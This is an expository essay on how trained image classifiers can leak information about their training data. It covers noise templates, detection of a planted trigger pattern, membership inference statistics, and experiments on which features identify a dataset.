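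Dai's percentages measure how often the networks gave each answer, not how confident they were. A network that gave "bird" a probability of 11% and every other class slightly less would still classify all noise as "bird". According to *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), the ImageNet network Inception-v4 gave "kite", its top class for noise, an average probability of only 8.4%. By contrast, *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a handwritten-digit network that classified most random images with over 50% confidence.

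Low confidence would fit the findings of Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). Across eight datasets, they found that a network's output tends towards a constant prediction as its inputs become less like the training data. For a classifier, that prediction is close to the class proportions in the training set. They attribute this trend to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the constants in each layer come to dominate the output. This resembles Dai's idea about b, except that the constants add up over many layers.

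CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so this tendency would give each class about 10%, and some small difference would have to put "bird" ahead. The tendency also has exceptions, such as adversarial images. Dai found that w·x was not small for noise, which suggests that those networks may be another exception.

Dai's puzzle is therefore weak evidence that properties of a training set can be recovered from a trained network. Even if a property of the bird pictures is responsible, nobody has identified it from the networks' answers.

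### Averaging noise into templates

Noise images can reveal more when they are grouped by the label the network assigns them. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) adapted a technique from research on human vision. They gave a network a million images of random noise and averaged the images that received each label. An image that the network labels a 3 may by chance be slightly brighter where the strokes of a 3 would be. Averaging keeps what the images have in common and removes the rest of the noise.

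For a simple linear classifier, the method has an exact justification. If the classifier answers "A" whenever w·x is positive, and x is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, then

average of x over the images labelled A = σ √(2/π) · w / |w|

The average is therefore a scaled copy of the weights. A CNN is not linear, so its averages give only a first approximation of what it responds to.

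Borji and Lin applied the method to a small CNN that recognised the handwritten digits of MNIST with 99.2% accuracy. The network classified most of the noise as 8, but the noise averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. The researchers then used the ten averages as templates and gave each test digit the label of its closest match, which was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Templates made by averaging the training images were right 63.1% of the time, so the noise averages captured only part of the information in a crude average of the training set.

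On CIFAR-10, the gap was much smaller. The noise templates scored 23.7% and the average training images 28.7%. But people could not recognise the classes in these templates, perhaps because objects in CIFAR-10 are not centred and aligned like handwritten digits.

The noise templates from logistic regression, a linear classifier, did not look like digits, yet they scored 47.6%, well above the CNN's templates. A template shows what separates a class from the others, and those distinguishing features need not look like the class. Even a perfect template would therefore give a poor idea of the training pictures.

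The method did better at finding a pattern the researchers had planted. They put a small cross in the top-left corner of half the zeros in MNIST and relabelled those images as ones. A CNN trained on this set worked normally on clean digits but classified zeros with the cross as ones. The noise averages showed a strong response in the corner where the cross had been. The same happened with marked eights relabelled as nines and marked CIFAR-10 birds relabelled as cats.

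Here the network alone revealed a fact about its training set. But the mark was always in the same place and was strongly linked with the wrong label. A cue that moved around the picture would blur in the average. The method also doesn't show how many images carried the mark, and as few as three can be enough to create such an association.

The method works less well on larger problems. On ImageNet, Borji and Lin's best templates classified 0.18% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. The ResNet152 used to make those templates assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. The noise images were 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks were trained at 224 by 224, so these results may understate what the method can do.

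### Recognising the training images

*Membership inference* is testing whether a network trained on images an investigator already has. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues studied it with large CNNs in *Déjà Vu* (2018). Their test for a group of images uses only the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer, which tends to be highest for images it trained on.

The test compares two groups of images by their cumulative distributions, F and G. F(c) is the share of images in the first group for which the confidence is at most c, and G(c) is the same for the second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between them:

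d = max |F(c) − G(c)|

To find out where a group of images came from, the investigator measures its distance from each possible source and picks the closer one.

Between 10 and 20 images were enough to distinguish ImageNet's training set from YFCC100M, a collection of about 99 million photographs. This proves little about membership, since a network trained on ImageNet will be less sure about photographs that show none of its classes. Distinguishing the training images from ImageNet's own validation images is harder and took about 500 images. Even this result may not be due entirely to membership, because the two sets differ somewhat in content.

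The researchers' test for cheating is more careful. Someone could inflate a published score by adding validation images to the training set. To detect this, the test compares the network's confidence on the validation images with its confidence on a separate test set, and raises an alarm if d exceeds

t = √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m) / nm)

where n and m are the numbers of images and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 50,000 images in each set and a risk of 1%, t is about 0.010, so a gap of one percentage point is enough. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 with some of the 50 validation images per class added. Ten per class gave clear evidence of cheating for both networks, and one or two did not. Five gave a borderline result, with a p-value of 0.068 for ResNet-18 and 0.014 for VGG-16.

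#### Single images

Judging one image at a time is harder. A simple rule is to say that an image was in the training set if the network labels it correctly. When half the candidates are training images, this rule is right with probability

½ + ½ (training accuracy − accuracy on new images)

The difference in brackets is also the average memorisation score, so this rule does no better than guessing on a network that memorises nothing. A better rule classifies an image as a training image when its loss falls below a chosen threshold. The table gives the accuracy of both rules on ImageNet, in per cent, where guessing scores 50%.

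| Network and augmentation | Correct-label rule | Loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, none | 76.3 | 90.4 |
| ResNet-101, flips and small shifts | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-101, flips and random crops | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| VGG-16, none | 77.4 | 90.8 |
| VGG-16, flips and small shifts | 71.3 | 79.5 |
| VGG-16, flips and random crops | 63.8 | 64.3 |

The held-out images came from the same pool as the training images, so a difference between sources can't explain these results. Augmentation, which is used to train most networks, hides much of the evidence. The figures are a lower limit on what the networks reveal, because a better attack could uncover more.

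A rule with 68% accuracy is of limited use when training images are rare among the candidates. Suppose the rule flags 68% of training images and 32% of others. If one candidate in 100 was in the training set, only about 2% of the flagged images will be training images. Evidence from a group of images is much stronger, because the weak evidence from each image adds up.

Some of the evidence lies below the last layer. Sablayrolles and colleagues removed the last layer, retrained it on other images and repeated the attack. Its accuracy was still 73% to 75% without augmentation, and 59% to 61% with random crops. When they removed a larger block at the end of the network, accuracy fell to between 52% and 53%.

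Recognising an image takes far less information than storing it. Recording which 10,000 images out of 15 million belong to a set takes about 12 bits per image. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a network with about 300,000 parameters to recognise which images belonged to a set, and it did so for 20,000 tiny images with 90% accuracy. Membership inference therefore shows that training images are recoverable in a limited sense, in which the investigator must supply the images and the network only helps to confirm that they were in the training set.

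### Inferring the share of a class or group

An investigator who has none of a training set's images may want to know what share of the set belonged to one class or one group of people. Sablayrolles and colleagues quote a 2015 warning by Ateniese and colleagues that trained classifiers can reveal valuable information about their training sets. How much they reveal about these shares depends on what the investigator already knows.

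Class proportions are the easier case, because in an ideal network they shift the log odds of every picture by the same constant. An investigator could take new pictures of dogs and cats in known proportions, look for the constant that must be subtracted from the network's log odds to calibrate it on them, and use that constant to calculate the proportions in the training set. This assumes that the new dogs and cats resemble those in the training set.

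Unfamiliar inputs might also reveal the training set's class proportions, since Kang and colleagues observed that the network's outputs for such inputs drift towards those proportions. But they did not try to recover unknown proportions this way. They acknowledge that when the classes are equal in size, weak signals alone would also produce equal probabilities. In their theory, the network's final constant depends on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, so it matches the class proportions only if those examples have the same proportions.

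The share of a group within each class is harder to recover, even from an ideal network. Suppose a network tells smiling faces from non-smiling ones, and its training set has equal numbers of each. The table shows two invented training sets.

| | Women among smiling faces | Women among other faces | Women overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Set B | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

In set A, the odds that a face belongs to a woman are 3 to 1 for smiling faces and 1 to 1 for other faces. In set B, the odds are 1 to 1 for smiling faces and 1 to 3 for other faces, so both sets have an odds ratio of 3. If sex is independent of the other cues within each class, changing a man's face into a woman's adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the log odds of "smiling" in both networks. An investigator who measured exactly how much each network relies on sex still couldn't tell whether women were a majority or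 a minority of its training set.

The two networks differ by a constant 0.29 in the log odds they assign to every face, but a training set with four smiling faces for every three others would produce the same constant. The investigator could tell the two sets apart only by knowing the class proportions. Real networks add further errors because they rely too much on features that are easy to extract and too little on others.

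A network's accuracy on different groups is another clue to the makeup of its training set. Each of Serna and colleagues' six skewed face networks was most accurate on its training set's majority group. Every majority had a 90% share, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy could distinguish a 90% majority from a 70% one. Some groups may also be easier to classify than others, whatever their share.

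An investigator could quantify such clues by training many networks on sets with known shares and finding which behave most like the network under study. This requires similar pictures and knowing well how the original network was trained. Augmentation and training time also affect which cues a network relies on, so the effect of a wrong guess about the training method could easily be mistaken for a difference in the data.

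### What gives a dataset away

Membership inference uses a trained network to infer which images were in its training set. A related line of research trains a network to identify which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros, and later Liu and He, did this in the dataset bias experiments described earlier. Liu and He used three web-scale collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested which differences the networks use by keeping only one kind of information in the images at a time. For each kind, they altered a million training images from each of the same three collections in the same way and trained a new network on them. The table gives each network's accuracy on new images with the same alteration, where guessing scores 33.3%.

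| What the network receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects, without names | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| A map of object types | 69.8% |
| A long written description | 66.1% |
| Boxes with object names | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
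| Average colour | 48.5% |

Nearly every kind of information helps identify the dataset to some extent. Even average colour does, partly because YFCC's pictures are darker than those in the other datasets. The percentages don't add up to a total, because the same difference can appear in several kinds of information. A collection with many street scenes, for example, will differ in its objects, outlines and distances. When Zeng and colleagues cut the pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them, accuracy stayed close to 82%, so the network hardly needs the overall layout.

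In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate image generator on each collection, then trained a classifier to identify which generator had made a picture. The classifier was right 77.6% of the time, so the generated pictures had retained much of what distinguishes the training sets. But a generator is trained to produce pictures like those in its training set, whereas an object classifier only has to produce labels.

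### Content or resolution

*What Are We Really Measuring?* argues that tests of this kind mostly detect the resolution of the original files. The three collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them all to the same size before training leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The argument starts from Liu and He's puzzling finding that twenty experts averaged only 45.4% accuracy on a task that even a tiny network did with 72.4% accuracy.

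One experiment tested three trained networks on artificial textures with no objects in them. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a size most typical of DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. Because the networks classified the same kind of texture differently at different sizes, they must respond to resolution. The experiment doesn't show how much they rely on resolution in real photographs, where other evidence is available.

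Two further experiments are harder to interpret. Shrinking every picture to 112 pixels and enlarging it again lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. This weakens the traces of the original size, but it also removes real detail. The researchers also trained networks on only the difference between each picture and a shrunk and re-enlarged copy, and accuracy rose to 88–89%. They treat these differences as products of resizing, but shrinking removes the picture's own fine detail, which also depends on the camera and the subject.

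To measure differences in content alone, the researchers used DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and sorted its representations of the pictures into three clusters without using the dataset names. The clusters matched the datasets for 46.95% of the pictures. The researchers describe this as close to chance and conclude that earlier studies greatly overstated differences in content.

That conclusion goes too far. Clustering finds the largest divisions among the pictures, which need not follow the datasets even when the datasets differ. If one collection had twice as many pictures of people as another, the clusters might separate people from landscapes, with pictures from each collection in both. A classifier given only the written descriptions that Zeng and colleagues used, which should contain few traces of resizing, was right about 66% of the time, twice the rate of guessing. Content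 therefore distinguishes the collections fairly well, and resolution probably accounts for some of the remaining accuracy.

### Why an object classifier may ignore these differences

A network's ability to tell datasets apart does not show that an ordinary object classifier relies on the differences between them. A dataset classifier is trained to predict which dataset an image came from, so it can use any difference between the datasets. An object classifier trained on one dataset can use only the differences between its object classes. For example, if every class in a dataset has the same share of dark pictures, darkness can help identify the dataset but does not help the object classifier tell the classes apart.

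An object classifier can use a difference between datasets when that difference also helps to separate its classes. This can happen in a merged collection. Suppose 80% of the keyboard images come from DataComp but only 20% of the dog images do. Any trace that reliably identifies DataComp is then evidence for "keyboard" over "dog" with a weight of ln 4 = 1.39, whether it comes from the content or from the resizing software. A network might still ignore the trace if keyboards are easy to recognise.

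Testing for this requires the object classifier itself. One could save the same photographs at several sizes, resize them all for the network and measure how much the log odds of "keyboard" over "dog" change. If they change, retraining the classifier with the same mix of file sizes in every class would show whether the training set was the cause.
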